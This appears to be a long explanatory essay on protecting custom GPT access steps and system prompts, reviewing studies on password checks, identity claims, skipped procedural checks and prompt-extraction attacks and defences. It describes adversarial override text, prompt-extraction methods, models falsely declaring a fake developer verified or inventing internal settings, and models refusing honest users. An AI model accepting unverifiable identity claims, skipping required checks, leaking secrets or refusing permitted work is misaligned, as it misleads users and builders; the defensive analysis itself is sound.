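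Asking a custom GPT to remember the number between conversations doesn't help, even if it replies that it will. In *Custom GPTs cannot access memory*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, RobertSpartacus described a GPT that was supposed to remember each user's workspace ID. Users got replies confirming that the ID was saved, but it was gone once the chat closed. Another member recommended storing such values in the builder's own database and fetching them through actions.

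Ordinary ChatGPT has a memory, but a lecturer who turns the prompt into a skill can't rely on it to keep users locked out. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the memory doesn't retain every detail and that users can review, change and remove what it holds, so a locked-out user could delete the record of the lockout.

The reset removes most of the protection that a limit on guesses provides. If the code were four random digits, someone with only three guesses would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding it. If they could open a new conversation after every three wrong guesses, their chance would rise to 3k in 10,000 after k conversations, and they would be certain to find the code within 3,334 conversations. The lecturer's actual code is even easier to guess, because the course number is probably in the prospectus and few words could follow it.

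A lockout stops only people who believe they are locked out. A student who mistypes the code three times may wait a day for the lecturer to reply, while someone determined to get in can open a new chat. The lecturer would do better to remove the Stopped state and have the assistant say where to find the code.

### What the model can verify

The lecturer's steps require the model to match a string, judge an answer and accept a statement about the world. The model can match strings fairly well and judge answers roughly, but it cannot check whether the statement is true.

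The course code is an exact string in the system prompt, so the model can compare it with what the student typed, but anyone who obtains the prompt also obtains the code. Websites avoid storing passwords by keeping a hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A model can't reliably compute a hash as it writes, so it needs the code itself. A skill could include a small program to make the comparison, but whether the program runs and how its result is used would still depend on the model.

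Assessing the answer about vitamins takes judgement, but models can apply written criteria quite well. Zhu and Yuan used GPT-5.4 to score most of their tests and compared some of its verdicts with those of trained people. On conditional rules, agreement was 0.84, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model tended to be slightly stricter than people in borderline cases, so it may refuse a student who gives an unusual but sensible answer. The lecturer can reduce this risk by stating what every acceptable answer must contain. Even if the model judged perfectly, a correct answer wouldn't show that the student had read the chapter, because many people could answer without opening it and any general chatbot will answer for those who can't.

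The typed confirmation is a claim about the outside world that the model cannot verify from the context. A student who bought the draft can type the same three words as one who wrote it. The model also cannot verify a user's claim to have paid, to be over 18 or to be a particular person.

How well a step screens visitors depends on the share of people who should get in who can pass it, divided by the share of people who shouldn't get in who can. Passing the step multiplies the odds that a visitor belongs by this ratio. If 95% of students have the code and 5% of strangers do, the ratio is 19. If half of all visitors are students, a visitor who enters the right code then has a 95% chance of being a student. If a student posts the code online and every stranger finds it, the ratio falls to about 1 and the code no longer distinguishes students from strangers. The confirmation has a ratio of about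 1 from the start, because nearly everyone who wants comments will type it. It may still be worth including as a reminder, provided that the lecturer doesn't treat it as evidence.

Builders can easily mistake checking a detail for checking who the user is. In OpenAI's snowboard shop example, the assistant asks for a phone number and "verifies" it by reading it back. This confirms that the assistant heard the number correctly, but not whose number it is. In another example from the guide, an internet provider's assistant looks up the caller's email address or phone number and treats their identity as confirmed if the lookup returns an account ID. The lookup uses evidence from outside the conversation, which the course assistant never does. But it shows only that the account exists, so anyone who knows a customer's phone number could pass.

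### When the model sets its own test

Suppose the lecturer adds marking notes for teaching staff but has no staff code, so they tell the assistant to ask whatever questions it needs to make sure that someone is on the staff. The assistant would then write the questions, choose what counts as a good answer and decide whether the person is on the staff, all without any independent information.

Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested what models do in this position by claiming to have helped develop each of five models: ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2. All five rejected the bare claim, and the four used through ordinary chat websites explained that they couldn't verify it from a conversation. The researchers then asked for questions that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user, answered whatever questions they got, and asked for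 a verdict.

Claude refused to set the test because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions but said good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and concluded that it could not verify the claim. Qwen and Mistral asked about supposedly private matters, such as undisclosed training data. They could not check the replies, which the researchers had compiled from public documents and general engineering knowledge. Both models still declared the user verified, and Qwen welcomed the "developer" back. Llama, which went through a longer version of the conversation, also accepted the claim. It then described internal settings it said it could see, some of which didn't fit the computer it was running on.

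Acceptance brought no extra permissions where the researchers asked about them. According to replies from Qwen and Mistral, the verdict changed neither what the models would disclose nor which tools they could use. Llama still refused to give out server names or secret keys.

Abbas and Xu's study is small and staged. It reports one outcome for each model, so it doesn't show how often any of them would make the same mistake, and Llama 3.2 was already an old model. Asking Qwen and Mistral whether their permissions had changed is also a weaker test than giving them a protected tool and seeing whether they used it. But the study does show that a model can correctly state that a conversation can't prove identity and then, a few messages later, accept one as proof.

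The mistaken verdict gave no extra permissions because the chatbots had no instruction to give a verified developer anything. This is less reassuring for access steps. In the course assistant, the lecturer's prompt ties the marking notes directly to the verdict, so a user who persuades the model to accept their claim also gets the notes. Abbas and Xu also warn that software may copy a verdict into a summary or a memory, where later steps treat it as an established fact. They recommend that models never issue such verdicts, and that identity come from a separate login system whose records neither the user nor the model can change.

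The reading question avoids part of this problem because the lecturer, who knows the chapter, wrote both the question and the standard for answering it. It works as a test of knowledge, but the lecturer shouldn't use it, or any harder version, to establish someone's identity.

### Drafting for honest users

Most users of the course assistant will be students trying to get through the steps, and clear wording can save them a lot of trouble. OpenAI advises schools to write a custom GPT's instructions as if training a new teammate, with clear roles, examples and rules. Its *Voice prompting* gives more detailed advice for spoken conversations, most of which also applies to typed ones.

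The guide recommends collecting one value at a time and first checking whether the user has already given it. A student who mentions the code in their opening message shouldn't have to type it again. It also recommends correcting a value only where the meaning is clear. Ignoring a missing hyphen in the course code is safe, but guessing at a missing letter in a tutor's email address could send a student's work to a stranger.

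When a value fails, the assistant should repeat what the student entered and ask for a correction, without revealing the correct code. A reply such as "I have RM240-SPRING, is that right?" lets the student spot swapped digits. A student who is simply refused may ask the lecturer for a code they already have. Students should also be able to correct one answer without repeating the rest, or start again if the conversation gets muddled.

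OpenAI warns that its newer voice model follows instructions more literally than earlier ones, and that overlapping uses of "always", "never" and "only" can make it rigid. If the model took a rule like "Never discuss anything until the student has completed all three steps" literally, it would not explain what the steps are. The lecturer's version names the two locked functions and lets the assistant help with everything else. OpenAI also suggests starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions only for behaviour that fails in testing, which should keep the lecturer from adding prohibitions against problems that may never occur.

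Before sending an email, the assistant should summarise what it is about to do and wait for a clear yes. It should report success only after the tool has returned a result. In a custom GPT, ChatGPT itself may ask the user to approve an action before it runs. These confirmations protect a student from sending the wrong thing, but someone who wants to misuse the tool will agree to them.

The lecturer should also plan for someone getting hold of the whole prompt. The course code should unlock nothing else, and the lecturer can change it every term. The feedback template should contain only what the lecturer would hand out in class, with no model answers for next year's essay or comments on real students. The staff marking notes and the email account password should be kept out of the prompt, with the password stored in the software that sends the messages.

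## How reliably models admit the right users and refuse the wrong ones

At the first step, the lecturer's assistant can turn away a student who typed the right course code (a false refusal) or admit someone who doesn't have the code (a false admission). It can easily avoid just one of these mistakes by admitting everyone or refusing everyone.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two mistakes together, and it changes with the mix of visitors. Let h be the share of visitors who have the code, s the share of those visitors the model serves, and r the share of everyone else it refuses. Then:

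accuracy = h·s + (1 − h)·r

A model that refuses every stranger but serves only 83.4% of people with the code is right about 85% of the time if nine visitors in ten have the code. If only one in ten has it, the same model is right about 98% of the time, although it still turns away about one in six people with the code. A builder therefore needs to know separately how often the model serves people with the code and how often it refuses strangers.

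### A single password

The most direct measurements come from PasswordEval, a test that Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. They had GPT-4o write 500 scenarios, each with a password and a short secret, such as the special ingredient in an award-winning dish. The system prompt tells the model being tested to reveal the secret only to a user who supplies the password, and never to reveal the password itself. Each scenario has one request with the correct password and one with a missing or incorrect password.

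A program then searches the replies for the exact text of the secret and the password. A refusal counts as correct if neither appears. A reply to someone with the password counts as correct if the secret appears and the password doesn't. The table gives the results for all 12 models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The last two columns give the results when the researchers added a fixed piece of adversarial text to the requests.

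| Model | Refused without password (%) | Served with password (%) | Refused, adversarial text (%) | Served, adversarial text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 87.6 | 36.8 | 36.2 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 99.4 | 58.4 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 63.4 | 95.0 | 22.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 85.8 | 88.0 | 11.8 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4 | 92.6 | 15.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 83.0 | 100 | 39.4 |
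| GPT-4o | 100 | 83.4 | 100 | 37.8 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 82.4 | 100 | 35.8 |
| o3 | 100 | 90.2 | 100 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 94.8 | 40.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 95.4 | 97.8 | 96.0 |

Without the adversarial text, the seven OpenAI and Google models refused almost everyone who lacked the password, and nearly all their mistakes were false refusals. GPT-4o served only 83.4% of people with the password, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the twelve models, failed to serve about one in twenty.

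In two of the false refusals that Sam and colleagues print, the user gave the right phrase but worded the message tentatively. One said they believed the phrase was right, and the other said it "should be" the one they then typed. The models may have refused because this wording resembles guessing. Two examples aren't enough to establish this, but many honest people write this way.

Among the small open models, Llama-3 3B served barely a third of the people with the password. Qwen-3 4B served 95% of them but disclosed the password in 36% of its replies to people who didn't have it. It disclosed the secret itself to only 1.6% of the people without the password, but anyone who sees the password in a reply can enter it in the next message.

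Builders should rely on the paper's tables over its closing discussion, which doesn't match them. The discussion describes leading models as excellent at serving people with the password and much less reliable at refusing people without it. All seven commercial models show the opposite pattern when there is no adversarial text. The description fits only Gemini 2.5 Flash and, to a lesser extent, Flash-Lite, when adversarial text is added.

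The scoring probably makes false refusals look somewhat more common than they were. A model that revealed the secret but also repeated the password got no credit for serving the user. The researchers also cut replies off at 100 tokens, or 400 for models that reason first, so some replies may have ended before they reached the secret. However, exact matching makes models look better at refusing the wrong users because it misses hints and paraphrases, so a perfect refusal score could hide some partial leaks.

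Sam and colleagues made the task easier by adding two worked examples to each prompt, one of a refusal and one of a success. The examples reduced false refusals by the GPT models and helped the other models slightly. The lecturer could also add a short example of a student giving the code and the assistant moving on.

### The same request with adversarial text

Every scenario used the same adversarial text, which was meant to convince the model that its rule no longer applied. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct refusals fell from 100% to 40.4%, though it still served nearly everyone with the password. GPT-4o still refused everyone without the password but now served only 37.8% of those who had it.

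If half the users had the password, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have an accuracy of 68.1% and GPT-4o 68.9%. These figures are similar, but one model revealed something to most users without the password, while the other refused most users who had it.

Sam and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything that resembles a known attack. Few honest users would include such text, but a student writing about how people manipulate chatbots could paste in a draft full of quoted attacks along with the right course code. A model like GPT-4o might refuse to read it.

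The template hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's behavior, although the model belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Flash. A good result therefore applies only to the model tested, and a builder who switches to a cheaper version can lose most of the protection even if the prompt stays the same.

The researchers also tried strings of characters found by automated search and messages written by another model. They developed both against small Llama models and reused them on the other models. Both generally did less damage than the template, but with the search-based strings, GPT-4o still served only 65.4% of honest users. Measuring what a person can achieve by adapting to each refusal requires separate tests.

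### Longer sequences and visible reasoning

In a harder version of PasswordEval, the prompt lists between 2 and 10 passwords, and the user has to give them in order, one per message. In the conversations that should end in a refusal, the user gives the right number of passwords but gets one wrong, perhaps by a slight misspelling, so a model can't succeed just by counting messages.

Models tended to refuse less reliably as the list of passwords grew, though Gemini 2.5 Flash remained largely reliable. With most of these models, someone who knew all but one password was more likely to get in when the list was long, so adding passwords may not make a tool safer. The published results cover only refusals, so they don't show how many honest users got through a long sequence. The test also used wrong entries rather than correct entries in the wrong order, so it provides little evidence of whether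 models enforce the order.

Reasoning before answering helped little. With one password, it raised the share of honest users served by Qwen-3 14B from 88.6% to 91.6%, but it made Qwen-3 8B less accurate and more likely to disclose the password.

Passwords also leaked through the models' reasoning. In one scenario, a user asks for a campfire story but has forgotten the storyteller's password. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refuses, but the summary of its reasoning names both the story and the password. Across the test, its replies almost never disclosed either, but its reasoning summaries often contained the password. Qwen-3 14B's reasoning also contained passwords, despite an instruction in the prompt never to reveal them.

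Leaks are hard to avoid because a model that works through the rule in writing will tend to repeat its contents. Builders with their own app can hide the reasoning from users. Those who rely on someone else's chat website should check what it shows users before they put a code in the prompt.

### What several steps cost honest users

An honest user has to get through every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. With three steps, 87% of honest users would get through at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 95.4% per step, and 58% at GPT-4o's rate of 83.4%. For 95% to get through, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

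These figures are approximate because failures at different steps are probably related. A student who words things tentatively may have trouble at every step, and confusion about the code can carry over into the reading question. If the same people failed every time, 95.4% or 83.4% would get through all three steps, the same as for a single step. If each step failed different people, 86% or 50% would get through. The figures for independent failures lie between these limits.

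The rates are also averages over 500 different prompts, while the lecturer has only one. That prompt might work for nearly every student, or it might regularly fail for students who write in a certain way. Only the first of the lecturer's three steps is a password check, so the other two could have quite different rates.

When a model repeats the same tasks, it can succeed nearly every time on some and hardly ever on others. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 285 tasks governed by written procedures, running each model five times on each task. On the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 56.8% of attempts. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have succeeded all five times on about 6% of the tasks, but it did so on 45.2%.

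This matters for a student who is refused and tries again. If attempts were independent and succeeded at GPT-4o's rate, allowing one retry at each step would raise the share of students who get through from 58% to 92%. But if the student's wording caused the refusal, the same message may fail again. Sending the code on its own would probably work better. The lecturer's limit of three wrong codes makes retrying harder, because the model may count its own false refusals towards the limit.

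### Skipped checks

Access controls also require a model to finish every check before it acts. Customer-service agents must follow similar procedures, such as confirming someone's identity before moving money. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang et al., 2025) tested whether agents follow such procedures when given only written instructions.

The researchers also wrote each procedure as a program, which they used to judge the agent. To pass a task, the agent must break no rule, leave the database in the right state and make every required check before the main action. An agent that books a driving test without looking up the customer's age therefore fails, even if the customer turns out to be old enough. Some procedures also require checks in a set order, such as confirming that a customer has a registered vehicle before confirming that it is insured.

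The current version of the paper first released as *AgentOrca* (2025) has more than 900 test cases in seven areas of customer service. Of the 18 models tested, o4-mini-high did particularly well, while several other powerful models passed only 30% to 50% of cases. In the first version, GPT-4o passed 69% of 663 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. Results got worse as the conditions became more complex.

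MANTRA shows more precisely what goes wrong. For each task, Anand and colleagues generated a list of checks on the agent's tool calls, including calls it had to make, calls it must not make and calls that had to come in a certain order. They then sorted all 10,895 failed checks by cause:

| Cause of the failed check | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
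| The agent never made a call that an ordering rule referred to | 18% |
| The agent made the calls in the wrong order | 2% |

These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all attempts, so the 2% isn't how often agents got the order wrong. An agent could only make an ordering mistake if it made both calls, and it often left one out. The six models were mostly small, and stronger ones would presumably fail less often. Missing required calls were the largest category of failure for every model and in every area tested.

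Most of the calls agents skipped were lookups, such as checking stock or reading order details. In one task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order. Qwen3.6, the strongest model overall, looked up six things, found that the order could no longer be changed and did not try to change it. On all five attempts, two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to change it.

A model can skip a required check and still reach the correct outcome. In tasks that ended correctly, *PolicyGuide* (2026) found that an ordinary agent had omitted a required lookup before 25.4% of its successful changes to airline records and 47.6% of those to retail records. A builder who looks only at whether the right people got in could miss the same problem.

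Much newer models also act too soon. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two sets of agent software. On single-action tasks, in 37% to 67% of the runs in which an agent acted, it did so at least once before gathering the required evidence. When agents acted after completing their checks, they got the action right at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten setups. Nobody had given these agents a list of the checks, so they would probably do better with explicit access steps.

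Lin and colleagues also asked three of the setups to judge, from a written description, whether an action should go ahead. The models were right at least 95% of the time, but when they had to investigate and act on the same cases, they succeeded at most 52% of the time. So a builder can't show that access steps work by asking the model whether a particular user should get in.

In the same experiments, agents still acted in about half the cases when the researchers removed a decisive record, but in only 6 to 10 of 43 cases when the requester also claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. A student's claim to have entered the code earlier might similarly make a model less likely to grant access, although the experiments tested a single claim, not sustained persuasion.

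The lecturer's assistant is more likely to skip a step than to ask for the confirmation before the reading question. The comparison with lookups isn't exact, because the model has to wait for a user in an access step but can do a lookup alone. It fits best when a step involves both waiting for a user and looking something up. For example, if the lecturer gave each student a different code and stored the codes in an attached file, the assistant might accept a plausible code without opening the file.

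Skipping also weakens the case for adding more steps. A model that goes straight to commenting on the draft skips all three steps at once, so they don't add the protection they would if a stranger had to defeat each one separately. Each step also adds another chance that an honest user is wrongly refused. The lecturer should therefore keep a step only if, like the reading question, it has a purpose besides making the code harder to get round.

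### Reducing one mistake without increasing the other

Nobody seems to have published PasswordEval results for 2026 models, but related tests suggest that builders can sometimes improve refusals with little harm to honest users. In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SOPBench on six models and reported results for permitted and forbidden requests separately. With the original written procedures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly handled 74.4% of permitted banking requests and 68.6% of forbidden ones.

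The researchers then reorganised the procedures into a separate sequence for each kind of request. Each sequence paired every condition with a way to check it and told the model to refuse if the condition failed. Correct refusals rose to 93.0%, while correct handling of permitted requests fell by one task out of 39, to 71.8%.

The new text looked like computer code, but an ordinary prose version with the same content did about as well overall. Adding the checking methods to the end of the original text helped much less, so the improvement seems to have come largely from putting each check where the model had to use it. Reorganising the text made no overall difference for Qwen3.7-Plus, which had done well with the original. The lecturer's prompt already gives each step its own exit condition, but only the first two steps include instructions for when a student doesn't meet it, and the confirmation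 step needs them too.

Yu and colleagues also tried software that showed the model only the current part of the procedure. On the banking tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash then refused all 86 forbidden requests correctly. But GPT-4o-mini's overall score dropped from 75.2% to 48.8%, partly because it kept making checks after finishing the task. The researchers still recommend hard controls on the tools themselves for any action that can't be undone.

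Other safeguards also affect models differently. *CredLeakBench* (2026) measures how often agents leak credentials and how many legitimate tasks they complete. Guidance on verifying domains improved both results for five of seven models. A policy for using a vault of stored credentials had less consistent effects. With it, GPT-5.6-luna leaked less and its task completion rate rose by 46.9 percentage points. Gemini 3.6 Flash's leakage fell by 10.5 points, but its completion rate fell by 56.3 points.

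Guo and colleagues trained models to avoid needless refusals. In one exercise, the system message contains a secret PIN, and a user asks for a made-up PIN to use in testing. Another model rewords this harmless request to look forbidden, and the model being trained must still answer it. The course assistant faces a similar problem when a student asks where to find the course code, which resembles a request for the code itself.

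A newer model won't necessarily follow procedures better. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites results from SOP-Bench, a separate test despite the similar name, in which Claude 4 Opus completed 72.4% of tasks and the later Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 63.3%. Anthropic's Opus models are larger than its Sonnet models, so age wasn't the only difference.

A second model that checks the first can make mistakes of its own. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a checking model reviewed an airline agent's actions before they went ahead. It blocked a valid change because the customer's confirmation, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment", lacked particular wording that the airline's policy didn't require. In another case it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and only the booking system's balance check stopped the transaction.

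The lecturer's confirmation step can lead to the first of these mistakes because it asks students to type MY OWN WORK. A student who replies "yes, I wrote it myself" has confirmed just as clearly, but a model that follows the prompt literally may refuse them. Since the step is only a reminder, the prompt might as well accept any clear statement that the work is the student's own.

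## When users get hold of the instructions

The lecturer's system prompt contains the course code, the reading question and the standard for answering it, the phrase students have to type, and the feedback template they are supposed to unlock by completing the steps. A student who gets the assistant to print its prompt sees the code, the order of the steps and most of the locked material in one reply, and can read the template without going through the steps.

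An ordinary members' website stores its login program, passwords and members' pages separately, so someone who sees the program gets neither the passwords nor the pages. A model can work only with what is in its context, so a builder who relies on the prompt alone has to put the access code, the rule for checking it and the locked material all in the prompt.

### Leaked codes, rules and content

If a student learns only the course code, perhaps because it appeared in the model's visible reasoning, the reading question still sends people back to the chapter, and the lecturer can lock out strangers again by changing the code. But the lecturer has to find out about the leak first, and the builder of a custom GPT can't read users' conversations. Separate codes for each person don't help if they are all in the prompt. If the grant consultant listed a code for each of 40 clients in order to cancel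 them individually, a single disclosure would reveal all 40.

A leaked rule shows which steps exist and what satisfies them, and changing the code doesn't undo this. The reading question stops working as a test once students can see that any answer mentioning income or exercise will pass, but it can still help someone who wants to learn. The consultant's request for a budget is just as useful when clients know about it in advance, because they arrive better prepared.

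Users can also learn rules without seeing the prompt. OWASP, a community that publishes lists of common software security risks, warns in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that people can almost certainly work out many of a model's rules by sending messages and watching the replies. A step that works only while its rule is secret is therefore a poor choice even if the prompt never leaks.

If the locked content leaks, the steps no longer protect anything. The lecturer can write a new template but can't take back the old one. The email tool is different because a student who has copied the prompt still has to get the model to make a tool call to send anything from the lecturer's account. But the student can read in the prompt what to type to unlock the tool.

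### How often live apps disclose their prompts

In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) extracted the system prompts of 97.2% of the custom GPTs they tested. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) sent one basic request to the top-ranked GPTs in each category of OpenAI's store, and 80.2% disclosed their instructions. Wu, Wu and Zheng also obtained details of all 40 custom tools and 24 uploaded files that they asked about.

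In the broadest of these measurements, *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (June 2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 apps from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, Coze, and platforms run by Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose apps of varying popularity and purpose, and used extraction requests that anyone could find in online security communities. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 (89%) leaked their instructions, with rates between 81.0% and 93.5% on every platform.

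Because the real prompts were hidden, the researchers needed a way to tell leaked prompts from ones the model had made up. Where they could contact an app's developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise they sent the same request ten times, and counted a leak only if at least seven replies gave consistent content and two researchers separately agreed. A model could still make up similar instructions each time, so the total may include some false leaks. It may also miss apps that would have revealed their prompts in response to other requests.

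About 52% of the leaking apps had instructions that forbade disclosure. This doesn't by itself show that such instructions are useless, because nobody knows how many of the apps that didn't leak had them too. But it does set a limit on how much they could have helped. Suppose all 136 apps that didn't leak had a prohibition. Then about 553 of the 689 apps with one leaked:

553 / (553 + 136) ≈ 80%

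If fewer of the 136 had one, the rate would be higher, so at least four in five of the apps that builders had tried to protect this way still leaked.

### What the leaked prompts held

Every leaked prompt contained the app's working logic, meaning its tasks and operating rules, which is enough for someone to copy much of what the app does. Some held more:

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking apps |
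|---|---|
| Working logic | 100% |
| Details of tools and workflows | 5.1% |
| Content from private documents | 4.7% |
| The developer's personal details, such as a phone number or home address | 2.9% |
| Access secrets, such as keys for outside services | 1.6% |
| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The access secrets came from only about 17 apps, but leaking them could cause immediate harm. One popular travel planner had the key to a mapping service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The category covers credentials for other systems, so it doesn't show how many apps had passwords for their users. Access steps would count as working logic, which always leaked.

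Leaked details about a tool can help someone misuse it. Yang and colleagues cite a reported weakness in Windsurf, a coding assistant, where knowing the prompt could help an attacker misuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files.

Yang and colleagues told 368 developers about the leaks. Many of those who replied were surprised because they had expected their prompts to stay private. Some removed personal details, and the travel planner's developer cancelled the exposed key. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The researchers note that, under its policy, OpenAI considers such problems a poor fit for its bug bounty programme because they aren't separate bugs it can fix directly.

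### Why a prohibition in the prompt gives way

To find out why prohibitions fail, Yang and colleagues examined the attention of three small open models. Whenever a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next one. The model first computes a score, ℓ, for each earlier token, and then turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

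The exponential exaggerates differences. A token whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

The researchers combined 10 system prompts with 100 prohibitions and 200 extraction requests, which gave 200,000 tests per model. For each test they compared the average attention on the prohibition with the average attention on the request:

D = A(prohibition) / (A(prohibition) + A(request))

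If D is 0.5, both get the same attention per token. D tended to be lower when an extraction succeeded than when the model refused, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this shift away from the prohibition "attention drift".

They then traced the difference to the scores. The model's internal representations of the prohibition and the request were about equally strong at first, but scores tend to be higher for text related to what the model is about to write, and a model's answer is usually related to the user's message. In Mistral-7B, 8.7% of the request's tokens had scores of zero or more, compared with 5.8% of the prohibition's. The exponential then turned this small gap into a large one.

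This account fits the earlier finding that models can usually still state a rule while breaking it. The prohibition remains in the context but has too little influence on the reply. However, the evidence is a correlation, so low attention to the prohibition might accompany compliance with the user's request without causing it. The evidence also comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most commercial chatbots.

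### The cost of stronger protection

Builders on OpenAI's forum had argued about whether protective instructions were worth the drawbacks for honest users, but they hadn't measured the protection or the drawbacks. Yang and colleagues measured both. They gave the three models 50 real-world system prompts, sent each model 200 extraction requests, and wrote about 5,000 ordinary requests to test whether the apps still worked. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

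The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. A lower leakage score is better, while higher scores are better in the other columns.

| Defence | Leakage | Quality of ordinary replies | Similarity to the undefended app's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written prohibition | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper, which checks replies for leaks | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt's text with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
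| SysVec, which puts learned numbers deeper in the network | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA, the researchers' own method | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The written prohibition did the least to stop leaks and disturbed honest users the least. On this evidence, both sides of the forum dispute were partly right, because a short prohibition causes little disruption but doesn't protect much.

PromptObfuscation and SysVec nearly stopped the leaks by removing the readable prompt from the context. But they have to learn the prompt's effects from examples, which rarely cover everything a detailed prompt does. In a separate test with a larger model, PromptObfuscation preserved a chatbot's persona but badly disrupted an app with a long list of rules. Access steps are rules too, so a method like this could make the lecturer's assistant skip a step or refuse students who have the right code.

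AREA leaves the prompt's text unchanged and adds a short run of learned numbers just after the prohibition. The researchers train these numbers to increase attention to the prohibition, produce a set refusal when someone tries to extract the prompt, and keep ordinary replies close to those of the undefended app. Training takes about nine minutes per prompt on one powerful processor. Because this training targets the refusal directly as well as attention, AREA's success doesn't settle whether attention drift causes the leaks.

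AREA also weakened under repeated attacks. In the hardest test, another model kept revising its requests, and the researchers selected the best ones by comparing the replies with the real prompt, which an outsider couldn't do. After 90 rounds, the replies had become much closer in meaning to the prompt, although they mostly paraphrased it. A student might not get the course code from a paraphrase but could still learn which answers to the reading question will pass. Giving less priority to ordinary replies in training restored much of the protection.

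The lecturer can't use AREA or either of the methods that replace the prompt. All three need access to the model's internal workings, which the builder of a custom GPT doesn't have, so the platform would have to provide them.

### Longer protective text

Builders can write a better prohibition, and one experiment seems to show that this works. Wu and colleagues rebuilt some of the GPTs whose details they had extracted, adding text that described common attacks and gave the model a harmless passage to offer instead of its instructions. Extraction fell from 96.3% to zero, even for the most successful of 13 methods. Similar text for tools and files reduced leaks of their details from 100% to an average of 14.8%.

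But the 13 methods were fixed, and the researchers knew them when they wrote the defence. Nobody then tried to get round it. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the defence made the GPTs less helpful, and they describe it as a proof of concept.

*Just Ask* (2026) gives a less encouraging result for four models that were recent at the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. It scored how closely the extracted text matched the real prompt in meaning, where 1 would be identical. Without a defence, the average score was 0.719. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average by 6.0%, though Claude's score rose slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616. A defence that described the known kinds of attack lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

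Wu and colleagues checked whether a GPT printed its instructions when asked, whereas the score in *Just Ask* also rises when a model discloses part of the prompt or paraphrases it. That score can overstate leakage. Yang and colleagues noticed that models which refused but explained why got higher similarity scores, because the explanation was about the same subject as the prompt. So protective text may well stop a model from reciting its prompt but not from describing what the prompt does.

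Stopping the model from reciting its instructions helps protect the course code, but may do less to protect the template, since a good description may be nearly as useful as the original. Longer protective text could also lead the model to refuse legitimate questions, because a student who asks what the steps are is asking about the instructions.

Builders with their own app can put a defence outside the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a program that looks for connections between a user's successive messages, since someone repeatedly trying to extract the prompt tends to send related ones. Against two automated attacks that adapted to the replies, AdvGuard kept exact leaks of the prompt to 1% or less and partial leaks to 1–9%. A custom GPT's builder can't add a program like this because ChatGPT handles the conversation.

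### Newer models guarding a single secret

The figures for live apps don't show how much leakage depends on the model, because Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms in their results. NEVAN, a November 2026 audit, addresses this by giving every model the same prompt.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) audited 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. Each model's system prompt contained a random string of 16 letters and digits, with an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a person then tried to obtain the string. A program searched every reply for an exact match and hid the string from the agent, so that the agent couldn't carry it from one conversation to the next.

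Of the 363 models, 296 disclosed the string at least once, which is 86% of those the researchers could test. Another 50 never disclosed it, and the researchers discarded 17 that they couldn't test, for example because they produced only audio. Requests the researchers had prepared in advance worked on 234 of the 296, and the agent got the string from 59 more while running unattended for about five and a half hours.

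The 50 include many of the leading models of late 2026, and about half are OpenAI's. The table gives examples from the larger developers.

| Developer | Disclosed the string at least once | Never disclosed it in the audit |
|---|---|---|
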